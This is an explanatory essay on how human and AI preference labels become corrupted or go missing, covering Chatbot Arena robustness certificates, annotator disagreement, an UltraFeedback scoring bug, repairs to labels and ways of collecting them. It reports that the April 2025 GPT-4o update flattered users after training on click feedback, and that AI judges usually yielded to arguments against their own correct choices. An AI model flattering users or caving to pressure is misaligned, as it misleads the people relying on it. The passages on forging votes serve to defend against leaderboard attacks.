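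Their method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A before every vote. For a bet of size λ, between 0 and 2, a win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2 and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2. A tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that A is better than B, if all the votes are genuine.

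Bad votes can inflate the gambler's wealth, but each one only by a limited factor. A forged win for A multiplies it by 1 + λ/2. Changing a loss into a win replaces a factor of 1 − λ/2 with one of 1 + λ/2. On a logarithmic scale, the most that one bad vote can add is

$$c_{\text{forged}} = \log\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\right), \qquad c_{\text{altered}} = \log\frac{1+\lambda/2}{1-\lambda/2}$$

If the gambler ends with wealth K, the number of bad votes that the claim can withstand is

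$$\frac{\log(K/20)}{c}$$

rounded down, where c is the cost for the type of bad vote in question.

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes and λ is 0.2. Each win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9, so the $1 grows to about $3.4 million. The logarithm of K/20 is 12.05. A forged vote can add 0.095 to this logarithm and an altered one 0.201, so the claim withstands 126 forged votes or 60 altered ones. A simple count would give higher limits of 200 forgeries or 100 alterations, the numbers needed to turn a tie into A's 200-vote lead. The certificate is stricter because it also allows for luck in the genuine votes.

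An altered vote does about twice as much damage as a forged one because it takes a vote away from B as well as giving one to A, as in the two-to-one rule for worst-case errors. The ratio here is slightly above two, at 2.1, because removing a loss undoes a multiplication by 0.9, which raises the gambler's wealth by 11%, while a forged win raises it by 10%.

The larger allowance for altered votes is necessary only if the attacker sees each vote before changing it. If the two models are evenly matched, an attacker who overwrites votes blindly will waste about half the changes on votes that A had already won, so the smaller allowance is enough. Khosravi and Huo simulated 5,000 votes on an evenly matched pair and let an attacker turn A's first 20 losses into wins. The certificate for forged votes wrongly favored A in 94% of the runs, while the one for altered votes did so in no more than 5%.

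In practice the method combines 14 bet sizes, because the best size depends on how far ahead A really is. The 5% limit covers the whole voting period, so it still holds if an attacker watches the published results and casts all the forged votes at the most damaging moment. If the models' chances of winning change over time, the certificate shows only that A had an advantage at some point. A variant of the method covers A's average advantage so far, but it tolerates 3% to 9% fewer bad votes on clearly separated pairs.

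### What 1.8 million votes can support

Khosravi and Huo applied the certificates to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 AI models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The table shows five of the most frequently compared pairs. The lead is wins minus losses, and the last two columns show how many bad votes each claim withstands.

| Claim | Votes | Lead | Forged votes | Altered votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
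| Llama 3 70B is better than Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Llama 3 70B is better than Snowflake Arctic | 6,418 | 1,923 | 1,771 | 862 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet is better than Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 400 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus is better than GPT-4 (0125 preview) | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo is better than Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | no certificate | no certificate |

The clearest orderings withstand about 2,000 forged votes, which is most of the higher-ranked model's lead. When the lead is small, nearly all of it is needed to rule out luck, leaving little margin for forged votes. Claude 3 Opus was 222 votes ahead of the GPT-4 preview, but 12 forged votes would be enough to void the certificate for that ordering.

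Testing a whole leaderboard requires stronger evidence for each claim than testing a single pair, because some of the thousands of claims will look convincing by chance. With 129 AI models, there are 16,512 possible claims that one model is better than another. Dividing the 5% error rate among them raises the required wealth from $20 to about $330,000. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 53 forged or 26 altered votes when tested alone, but it received no certificate when all the claims were tested together. Only 613 claims received one, although most pairs had no votes in the 120-day period tested.

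Ordinary confidence intervals offer much less protection than the certificates. Khosravi and Huo repeatedly resampled the votes for three close pairs of models while an attacker promoted the slightly weaker model. A standard 95% interval, recomputed as votes came in, supported the wrong order at some point in 40% of the runs after a burst of 100 forged votes, and in all of the runs after 100 altered votes. The matching certificates were wrong in about 1% of the runs.

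### Withheld votes and narrow leads

These certificates do not cover withheld votes, which Khosravi and Huo leave as an open problem. The bet's arithmetic suggests that hiding a loss should do slightly more damage than forging a win (0.105 against 0.095 when λ is 0.2). The two add up to the damage from an altered vote, since changing a loss into a win amounts to deleting the loss and forging a win. A platform would still need to know how many votes could be missing, and it can't count opinions that visitors never submit.

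GPT-4 Turbo led Claude 3 Opus by 69 votes. Deleting 69 of its wins or forging 69 votes for Claude 3 Opus would produce a tie, and altering 35 of its wins to favor Claude 3 Opus would put that model ahead. Selectively missing votes could also erase the lead without an attacker. About 35% of the votes were ties, so the lead would disappear if people who preferred GPT-4 Turbo were only 3% less likely to vote than those who preferred Claude 3 Opus. For Llama 3 70B to lose its lead over the 8B version in this way, its supporters would have to be about 46% less likely to vote.

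If a reward model misorders two outputs that are almost equally good, the error may not matter much, because best-of-N selection loses little by choosing the slightly worse one. On a leaderboard, the same small error can decide which company's AI model ranks first.

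## How labels from real annotators and users go wrong or missing

Researchers can count the wrong labels when they flip them on purpose, but not when the errors come from real annotators, because the true label is rarely on record. They usually measure agreement instead, which is the share of comparisons on which two people, or one person on two occasions, choose the same output.

### Agreement rates and what they imply

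Suppose every pair has one right answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability h. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

$$a = (1-h)^2 + h^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad (1-2h)^2 = 2a - 1$$

A label with flip rate h keeps at most (1 − 2h)² of its information, so if two annotators agree 80% of the time, each label would keep at most 60%.

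*TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data automatically. Its human annotators compared 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% the paper gives for comparison. Agreement on HH-RLHF is lower. Wu cites a rate of about 63% between researchers and the dataset's annotators, and the 50 online workers in Wu's own study matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

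People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of the comparisons.

| Whose choices | Agreement | Error rate if every pair has one right answer | Most information a label can keep |
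|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's participants and the HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Researchers and HH-RLHF annotators | 63% | 25% | 26% |
| The same people three days apart | 68% | 20% | 36% |
| Human annotators in *TaP* | nearly 80% | 11% | 60% |

Wu takes the 63% agreement rate to mean that 10% to 15% of the HH-RLHF labels are noise, but labelers who erred that often would agree 75% to 82% of the time. The error rates in the table are also unreliable. They are too low if labelers share a bias, because shared errors raise agreement, and too high if some labelers disagree because they have different preferences.

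### Disagreement without error

Honest disagreement produces the same agreement formula as labeling errors. If a share p of people prefers output A and nobody makes a mistake, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% is therefore consistent with either a 20% error rate on questions with a right answer or an 80–20 split in preferences with no errors. If the split is real, the true reward gap is 1.39, and a developer who corrected for 20% flipped labels would make it infinite.

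*Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists several sources of disagreement other than error, including ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values. According to research that Wu cites, annotators' preferences diverge for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more toxic behavior online gave higher ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones, a pattern that random slips would not produce. But personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The researchers also chose many borderline requests, so people probably disagree less on ordinary data.

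Sometimes the label format causes the disagreement. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but many developers use a version with a single verdict for each prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, choosing between them means favoring one of these values. Two annotators could therefore agree about every quality of both answers and still choose differently.

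### Raters who contradict themselves

Some answers do not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such answers in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses from 1 to 100. In one PRISM exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the AI offers to help. One participant saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

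Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to confusion about the task. These counts cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common such answers are overall.

PluriHarms allows a better estimate, though it depends on only three pairs of requests that a researcher judged to have the same meaning. In 16.7% of 281 observations, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The dataset excluded people who failed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these differences.

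The paper's appendix does not support its best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of requests. For each of 150 requests, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them gave a score above 50. The majority changed on 17 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

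The abstract also says that filtering shifted the mean rating by more than 13 points. In the detailed results, 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. Dropping a random half of the raters would also change some majorities, because so many of the requests are borderline.

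The measure of consistency can also make careful raters look inconsistent. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they vary across all topics. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones on the same topic will look less consistent than someone who rates everything on that topic as dangerous. This could partly explain why the consistent raters gave higher harm ratings.

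Even a perfect measure of consistency could not show that labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person would give the same answers every time, but would be judging how informative the responses are instead of how helpful they are, as the developer intended.

### Annotators rarely notice a swapped choice

Annotators asked to review their stored labels may not notice that some are wrong. Wu tested this by having 50 participants each compare 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, the website showed only the chosen answer and asked for a written reason, but four times per person it showed the rejected answer and presented it as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 people missed all four.

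The study measures how often people object when someone misreports their choice. Each swap came after the participant had chosen, so an ordinary annotation platform would already have stored the right label. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that any labels are wrong.

The written reasons suggest that many participants had not changed their minds. In 69 cases the reason fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either answer. Only 42 reasons (21%) clearly described the swapped answer. Nine participants who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed but didn't say so at the time.

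Professional annotators might notice more swaps, since many of their platforms keep both answers on the screen. Wu tested only online workers who had little reason to care about the answers. Having to write a reason could have made these workers look more closely, or pushed them to justify whichever answer was in front of them.

AI judges have a different weakness, which is that they tend to give in to arguments against their choice. Wu calmly told 15 AI models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when Wu reported the choice correctly and then argued that the other answer was much better, the 13 models with valid results gave in at a median rate of 91%.

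### A bug that more labelers would have repeated

Software can corrupt labels after a labeler has judged correctly. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. In 2023, staff at Argilla, which makes software for reviewing data, sorted the examples by score and found that many answers with a perfect 10 had very negative critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), posted on GitHub, attributes this to a bug that turned the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones such as 10.

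Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 of the dataset's more than 62,000 prompts, or about 3%. Among the nearly 10,000 prompts whose best answer scored 9 or more, higher scores went with more negative critiques (correlation −0.60).

Three percent is a low error rate, but the bug moved some of the worst answers to first place. Errors of this kind did the most damage in the experiments with robots and rankings.

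Adding labelers would not have helped if their scores had gone through the same faulty step. Ten scores of 1 would have become ten scores of 10, in perfect agreement. High agreement between AI labelers, which exceeded 90% in *TaP*, therefore doesn't protect against this kind of error. Argilla found the bug because the critiques also recorded the labelers' judgments and the bug had not changed them. Finding every affected example was still difficult. A program that rates tone rated one critique 99% positive, although GPT-4 had written that the response didn't follow the instruction.

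Wu writes that correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. This overstates the bug's effect, because the bug was in only 3% of the examples and cannot explain most of those changes. Argilla discarded the overall scores and used an average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities instead. A model that Argilla trained on the new labels did better on a benchmark than a similar model trained on the old ones, but the improvement doesn't show how much harm the bug did, because the scoring method had changed too.

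### What silence means

Annotators tend to leave hard questions blank. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) describes fraud reviewers who return no label when they are unsure, and projects that record no label when annotators fail to reach a majority. The model then has fewer examples to learn from, and they are unusually easy.

Missing labels can become a bigger problem when a system selects which examples people are asked to label. Many systems select the examples with the least certain predictions, to get the most out of each label. If nobody labels an example, its prediction stays uncertain and the system selects it again, so much of the labeling budget can be wasted on examples that people will not label.

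Robinson and colleagues expect non-response to be most common where labels come from users' ordinary behavior, because users interact with only a tiny share of what they see. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study one such behavior, copying an AI's answer. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but one who doesn't may like it just as much. For example, people often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely have a reason to copy a friendly chat reply.

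Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and chat replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat replies they like, so they copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all chat replies. If a developer counts every uncopied answer as bad, the odds that a factual answer is good will look 16 times as high as the odds for a chat reply, although users like both equally often. Wang and colleagues simulated the missing feedback, so their results don't show how large this bias is in practice.

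Music ratings provide a rare direct measurement of the bias that arises when users choose what to rate. Yahoo collected ratings from 15,400 users on songs they had picked themselves, and also collected ratings of randomly picked songs. In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) grouped the songs into artificial topics and trained a model on the self-selected ratings. Its predictions for the random sample were off by 1.30 points on average. Giving more weight to the kinds of ratings that users seldom volunteer reduced this error to 0.83.

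The correction hardly improved the ranking of topics, from 0.746 to 0.751 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The selection bias therefore seems to have distorted the size of the predicted ratings much more than their order. If preference labels behave the same way, selective feedback would do more harm to a policy trained on the size of reward gaps than to best-of-N selection. But people choose songs for different reasons than they choose which AI answers to rate, so this is only a rough guide.

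### Thumbs-up buttons and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals the company already used, and concludes that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

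OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The update had added another reward signal, based on these clicks. OpenAI calls this signal often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw".

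OpenAI attributes the flattery to the clicks combined with other changes in the same update, which altered how the model used memory and recent data. It presents this explanation as an early assessment and does not estimate how much of the flattery came from each change.

The account also gives no figures on who clicked, so it doesn't show whether the labels were corrupted or missing. If most users enjoyed the flattery at the time, the clicks recorded their reactions correctly but were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, an assistant that serves people well over time. If most users disliked it but the ones who enjoyed it clicked more often, the problem was selective missingness. Both problems would have rewarded flattery, but getting more users to click would help only with selective missingness.

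OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. It tested the update on a small group of users and measured their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The results looked good, which can happen when a test shares a bias with the training data. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users seemed to like it.

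### How one defect turns into the other

An annotation project that doesn't let people skip comparisons can turn missing labels into corrupted ones. Suppose 1,000 people compare outputs A and B, and 450 prefer A, 150 prefer B and 400 have no preference. If they can't skip, those 400 must still choose an output, and their choices are recorded as preferences.

| What the 400 people do | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted gap |
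|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the question | 450 | 150 | 1.10 |
| Choose at random because they must answer | 650 | 350 | 0.62 |
| Choose B because it is longer | 450 | 550 | −0.20 |

Forcing a choice does little harm if undecided people choose at random, because the expected result is the same as recording 400 ties. A developer might prefer this smaller gap because it reflects how many people don't care. The harm is greater if undecided people share a habit in how they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to opinion surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people guess without one.

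Conversely, cleaning the data can turn honest disagreement or noise into missing labels. Suppose 75% of people prefer the better output in each of many pairs, a gap of 1.10. A team asks five people about each pair and discards every pair on which they split three to two. It keeps about 65% of the pairs, and 86% of the remaining votes favor the better output, which raises the gap to 1.80. If the team then keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, 98% of the labels favor the better output and the gap rises to 3.7. The gap grows even though every vote is genuine, because the team chose which votes to keep based on how people voted.

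Removing weak preferences has a similar effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" preferred the same one three days later 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. That makes the test labels more reliable but leaves out the close comparisons, which a reward model is probably most likely to get wrong. The difference in consistency is also uncertain, since it comes from 46 strong and 29 weak preferences and is only about 1.4 standard errors.

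Once a team has cleaned its data, nobody can tell from the remaining votes alone whether pairs were discarded or labels were flipped. If 86% of the votes on a set of similar pairs favor one kind of output, people may really prefer it 86% of the time, or 75% of the time with the contested pairs missing, or 95% of the time with a tenth of the labels flipped. The true reward gap would be 1.8, 1.1 or 2.9, respectively. The original votes, including those on discarded pairs, would reveal the deletions, but detecting the flips would take other evidence, such as questions with known answers.

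## Tests of ways to repair and collect feedback

A developer who suspects that a label is wrong can leave it alone, remove it or flip it. Removing it creates a missing label. Flipping it corrects the label if the developer is right and corrupts it if not. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench to compare these repairs, testing 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets.

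### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on it, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. Ten of the 13 cleaning methods form five pairs. The two methods in each pair identify suspect labels in the same way, but one removes them and the other flips them. One pair uses GPT-4o to score both outputs. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the labels with the smallest average reward gap. Two pairs use six public reward models. One of these flags a label when all six models score the rejected output higher, and the other when more than half do. The last pair compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each output. Each cell of the table gives the average score after removal, then after flipping.

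| How the method finds suspects | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models object | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
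| Most of the six object | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Fit between prompt and output | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also beat the uncleaned data in 13, and flipping beat it in three. Flipping did better than removal with the unanimous committee on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and with reward gaps and prompt fit on UltraFeedback. The prompt-fit result depends on how much data the method removes. The table shows the result for removing 40%, but removing 10% scored 4.17, which is better than flipping.

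The difference between 8.48 and 3.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF is by far the largest, and it probably exaggerates the advantage of removal. Removing only the labels that all six reward models reject cut the score to 3.27, while removing every label that most of them reject, a larger set that includes the first, raised it to 8.48. These opposite results are hard to explain by the quality of the labels. Removal does seem to help, because the majority vote also raised scores on this dataset with four other language models. Yeh and Li tested flipping with only one language model.

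The scoring may also favor the committee. Removing the labels that conflict with the committee's predictions leaves data that match those predictions, and a similar reward model then scores the result. Two other reward models gave much the same ranking, but one of them is from the same family as a committee member.

Flipping a label helps only if the labeler picked the wrong output. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the committee had rejected, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. The outputs were often generic or made up, so reversing their order fixed nothing. Some of the original labels were also correct.

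Two other methods in the benchmark select data by prompt instead of looking for wrong labels. One keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts, and the other keeps the 6,000 most varied. On HH-RLHF, this discards most of the data, yet the score rose from 6.00 to 6.72 and 6.77. Both methods also helped on PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly on HelpSteer2, but not on UltraFeedback. Missing labels can therefore be harmless or even useful if the developer chooses which ones to drop based on the prompts rather than the answers.

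Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected raised scores on all four datasets, even with the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*. That loss accounts for randomly flipped labels but can't repair a bad prompt.

### How sure a developer must be before flipping

Suppose 100 suspect labels all name B, and a share w of them is wrong. The people behind them really cast 100w votes for A and 100(1 − w) for B, which gives A a lead of 100(2w − 1). Leaving the labels alone records a lead of −100, removing them records zero, and flipping them records +100. The errors in the lead are

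$$\text{leave: } 200w \qquad \text{remove: } 100\,|2w-1| \qquad \text{flip: } 200(1-w)$$

Removal has the smallest error when w is between 25% and 75%. For example, if 60% of the suspects are wrong, A's true lead is 20, so removal is off by 20, flipping by 80 and leaving the labels alone by 120. If two thirds of the labels a method flags are wrong, it is therefore better to remove them. Flipping is better only when more than three quarters are wrong.

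This rule minimizes the error in the lead, but the reward gap can still be far off when that error is small. In the earlier example where half of 180 votes for B were false, removing all 180 brings A's lead close to the truth but makes the gap infinite. Counting each of them as half a vote for A and half for B gives a gap of 2.31, close to the true 2.20, but the developer has to know that half of them are false.

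Yeh and Li could not measure w because the datasets do not record which labels are correct. A developer could estimate it by asking the original labelers to repeat 100 randomly chosen suspect comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. The standard error would be at most five percentage points, but some labelers would change their answers for reasons other than correcting a mistake.

Without such a check, a filter can delete honest minority views, a risk that Yeh and Li acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 people each judge a similar pair of replies, one warm and one blunt. If 700 prefer the warm reply, 300 prefer the blunt one, and 5% of the labels flip by accident, the dataset has 680 labels for warm replies and 320 for blunt ones. A reward model that has learned the majority's taste will flag all 320 as suspect, but only 35 of them are wrong. Removing them deletes 285 correct labels, keeps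 the 15 false labels for warm replies, and leaves no sign that anyone disagreed. Under the rule, the flagged labels should be left alone because only 11% of them are wrong.

### Weighting the answers that arrived

Cleaning cannrestore missing labels, but other people's answers can sometimes substitute for them. Propensity weighting does this by giving each answer a weight of one divided by its propensity, which is the probability that the question gets an answer. An answer from a group that responds 20% of the time therefore counts five times.

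In the next example, 100 laptop users and 100 phone users compare outputs A and B.

| | Really prefer A / B | Response rate | Recorded votes for A / B | Weight | Weighted votes for A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop users | 30 / 70 | 80% | 24 / 56 | 1.25 | 30 / 70 |
| Phone users | 90 / 10 | 20% | 18 / 2 | 5 | 90 / 10 |
| Everyone | 120 / 80 | 50% | 42 / 58 | – | 120 / 80 |

The recorded votes favor B, and weighting restores A's true majority. But it also increases random error, because a few phone users now carry half the total weight. The 100 weighted answers are about as precise as 64 equally weighted ones.

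The correction also requires accurate response rates. If the developer believes that phone users respond 40% of the time, their weight falls to 2.5 and the result is a tie. Even accurate rates don't help if, among phone users, those who prefer A are more likely to answer. And if phone users never answer, there are no answers to weight. An observation floor prevents this last problem. It also limits the weights, since with a floor of 10% no answer counts more than ten times.

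### Learning from copies and silence

Propensity weighting requires a record of which questions went unanswered. When the only signal is that a user copied an answer, the developer cannot tell a dislike from a missing response. ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues propose for this problem, divides answers into four groups according to whether the user liked the answer and was inclined to act on it. Only answers that meet both conditions are copied, so the other three groups look the same in the log.

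The method trains one network to estimate the chance y that a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance t that the user acts. If nobody copied the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

In the earlier example, users liked 80% of the factual answers and 80% of the chat replies but rarely copied the chat replies. According to the formula, users liked 67% of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied chat replies. Training uses these probabilities as fractional labels for the uncopied answers, so the labels for both kinds of answer average the correct 80%.

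Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known ratings by hiding most of the feedback according to simulated copying habits. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each method explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
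| Best of the other methods | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Weighting alone did little because it still counted silence as dislike. ImplicitRM did best on this measure, though another method had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. When Wang and colleagues stopped ImplicitRM from learning how the chance of acting varied between answers, the share explained on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 79% to 65%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.84 when the reward model treated silence as dislike and 0.91 for the best alternative.

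Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities are correct, but the log doesn't contain enough information to check them. For example, users would copy 40% of answers if they liked 80% and copied half of those, or if they liked 50% and copied 80% of those. The equations for the two networks have the same form, so swapping the networks would explain the copies equally well. Confusing preference with the chance of acting on it may have done little harm in the simulation, where that chance depended on the true preference. It could do much more harm where people copy facts but seldom copy conversation.

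ImplicitRM also treats every copied answer as approved. When a user copies an answer to complain about it, this creates a corrupted label that the method does not correct.

### Paying people to skip

Some errors are easier to prevent than to repair. Most labeling platforms pay for each completed task, so workers have a reason to guess when unsure. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, add a skip button and a payment rule that makes it worth using.

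The developer hides some check questions with known answers among the others and chooses a confidence threshold T. A worker's pay starts at a base amount. Each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and each wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability c of being right, answering multiplies their expected pay by c/T, which raises it only when c is greater than T.

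With T at 75%, three check questions and a maximum of $1, a worker who skips all three questions earns the base of $0.42. A worker who gets two right and skips the third earns $0.75, and one who makes any mistake earns nothing. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule both gives workers this incentive and pays the minimum when every attempted check answer is wrong.

The rule also gives careless workers a reason to leave blanks, which do less damage than random labels. With ten check questions, a worker who guesses between two options earns a tenth of a cent on average, while one who skips every question earns 5.6 cents.

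Shah and Zhou ran preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, with more than 900 pairings of workers and tasks. They found that data quality often at least doubled at the same or lower cost. However, their questions had definite answers, such as whether a photo shows the Golden Gate Bridge, and questions about preferences often don't. If the developer used the majority's choice as the answer to a check question, people with unusual tastes would lose pay for answering honestly and would learn to skip. Their dissenting labels would then go missing, which can damage a reward gap almost as much as flipping them.

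### A budget for hard pairs

Whether skipping produces better data depends on how often people err on the pairs they would skip. Suppose a developer has $1,000, each answer costs $1, and 60% of pairs are easy and 40% hard. Labelers err at random on 5% of the easy pairs and on a share h of the hard ones. Both kinds of pair provide evidence about the same weak preference, and the developer gives every label equal weight.

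If s is one minus twice a label's error rate, a set of n labels is worth as many clean labels as the square of the sum of s, divided by n. Forcing an answer on all 1,000 pairs gives

$$\frac{\left[600 \times 0.9 + 400(1-2h)\right]^2}{1000}$$

If labelers skip every hard pair and a skip costs as much as an answer, 600 labels remain, and they are worth 486 clean ones. If labelers must answer every pair, their labels are worth 740 clean ones when h, the error rate on hard pairs, is 10%, but only 384 when h is 40%. The two designs are equally good when h is about 30%. If a skip costs less than an answer, the savings can pay for labels on more easy pairs.

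| Cost of a skip | Easy labels collected | Worth in clean labels | Skipping wins if h exceeds | The same if the developer weights labels by their error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 600 | 486 | 30% | never |
| $0.50 | 750 | 608 | 20% | 22% |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 810 | 5% | 5% |

The last column shows that part of the benefit comes from the developer not knowing which labels are unreliable. A label known to be noisy does no harm if its weight is small enough, so discarding it makes sense only when that saves money. If the errors on hard pairs all favor longer answers, forced labels also add a bias, and skipping those pairs becomes the better choice sooner.

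The calculation assumes that the easy pairs can replace the hard ones. This assumption fails if only the skipped pairs show how much people care about accuracy, as in the earlier example of labelers who skip fact-checking.

### Random answers and ties

A developer can also allow for guesses in the model. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that people called incomparable and assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, the probability of a label for A is

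$$0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

which never falls below 5% or rises above 95%. When a label contradicts a gap of 6, ordinary training pushes back with a gradient of 0.998, while this version pushes with 0.04. One careless click on an obvious pair therefore has little effect. The 10% is a fixed assumption, so it will be too high for some labelers and too low for others, and it doesn't help with errors that favor one kind of output.

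Tie labels help most when each pair gets only one label, because there are no other votes to offset a forced guess.

The tie button can also produce corrupted labels. If 90% of people prefer A but 30% of all labelers press "tie" to save time, A gets 78% of the vote and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. Randomly flipping 15% of the labels would shrink the gap by the same amount. A separate "I can't judge" button may reduce this problem by letting people without an opinion say so.

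### What a skip can teach

Skips can themselves be evidence. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) study an algorithm that chooses which questions to ask a labeler who may err or abstain. In their simplest case, the algorithm searches for the boundary between two categories on a line. For preferences, that boundary could be the length at which people stop wanting a longer answer.

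The algorithm repeatedly asks about points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the remaining interval. People should skip more often near the boundary, because the choice is hardest there. If they skip significantly more often at the middle than at the first quarter mark, the boundary must lie above that mark, so the algorithm discards the lowest quarter of the interval. It also compares the actual answers and uses whichever evidence becomes clear first.

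Using the pattern of skips can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to locate the boundary. If the chance of an answer and the labeler's advantage over guessing both grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary, Yan and colleagues' method needs about 100 questions to locate it to within 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier method that did not use the pattern of skips needs about a million.

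The saving disappears if the skip rate is flat near the boundary. If 68% of people skip at every nearby length, skips don't help locate the boundary, and the algorithm must rely on the noisy answers. The problem is worse for preference data if people skip long answers because they take time to read. The skip rate then rises with length regardless of what people prefer, and the search can move in the wrong direction.

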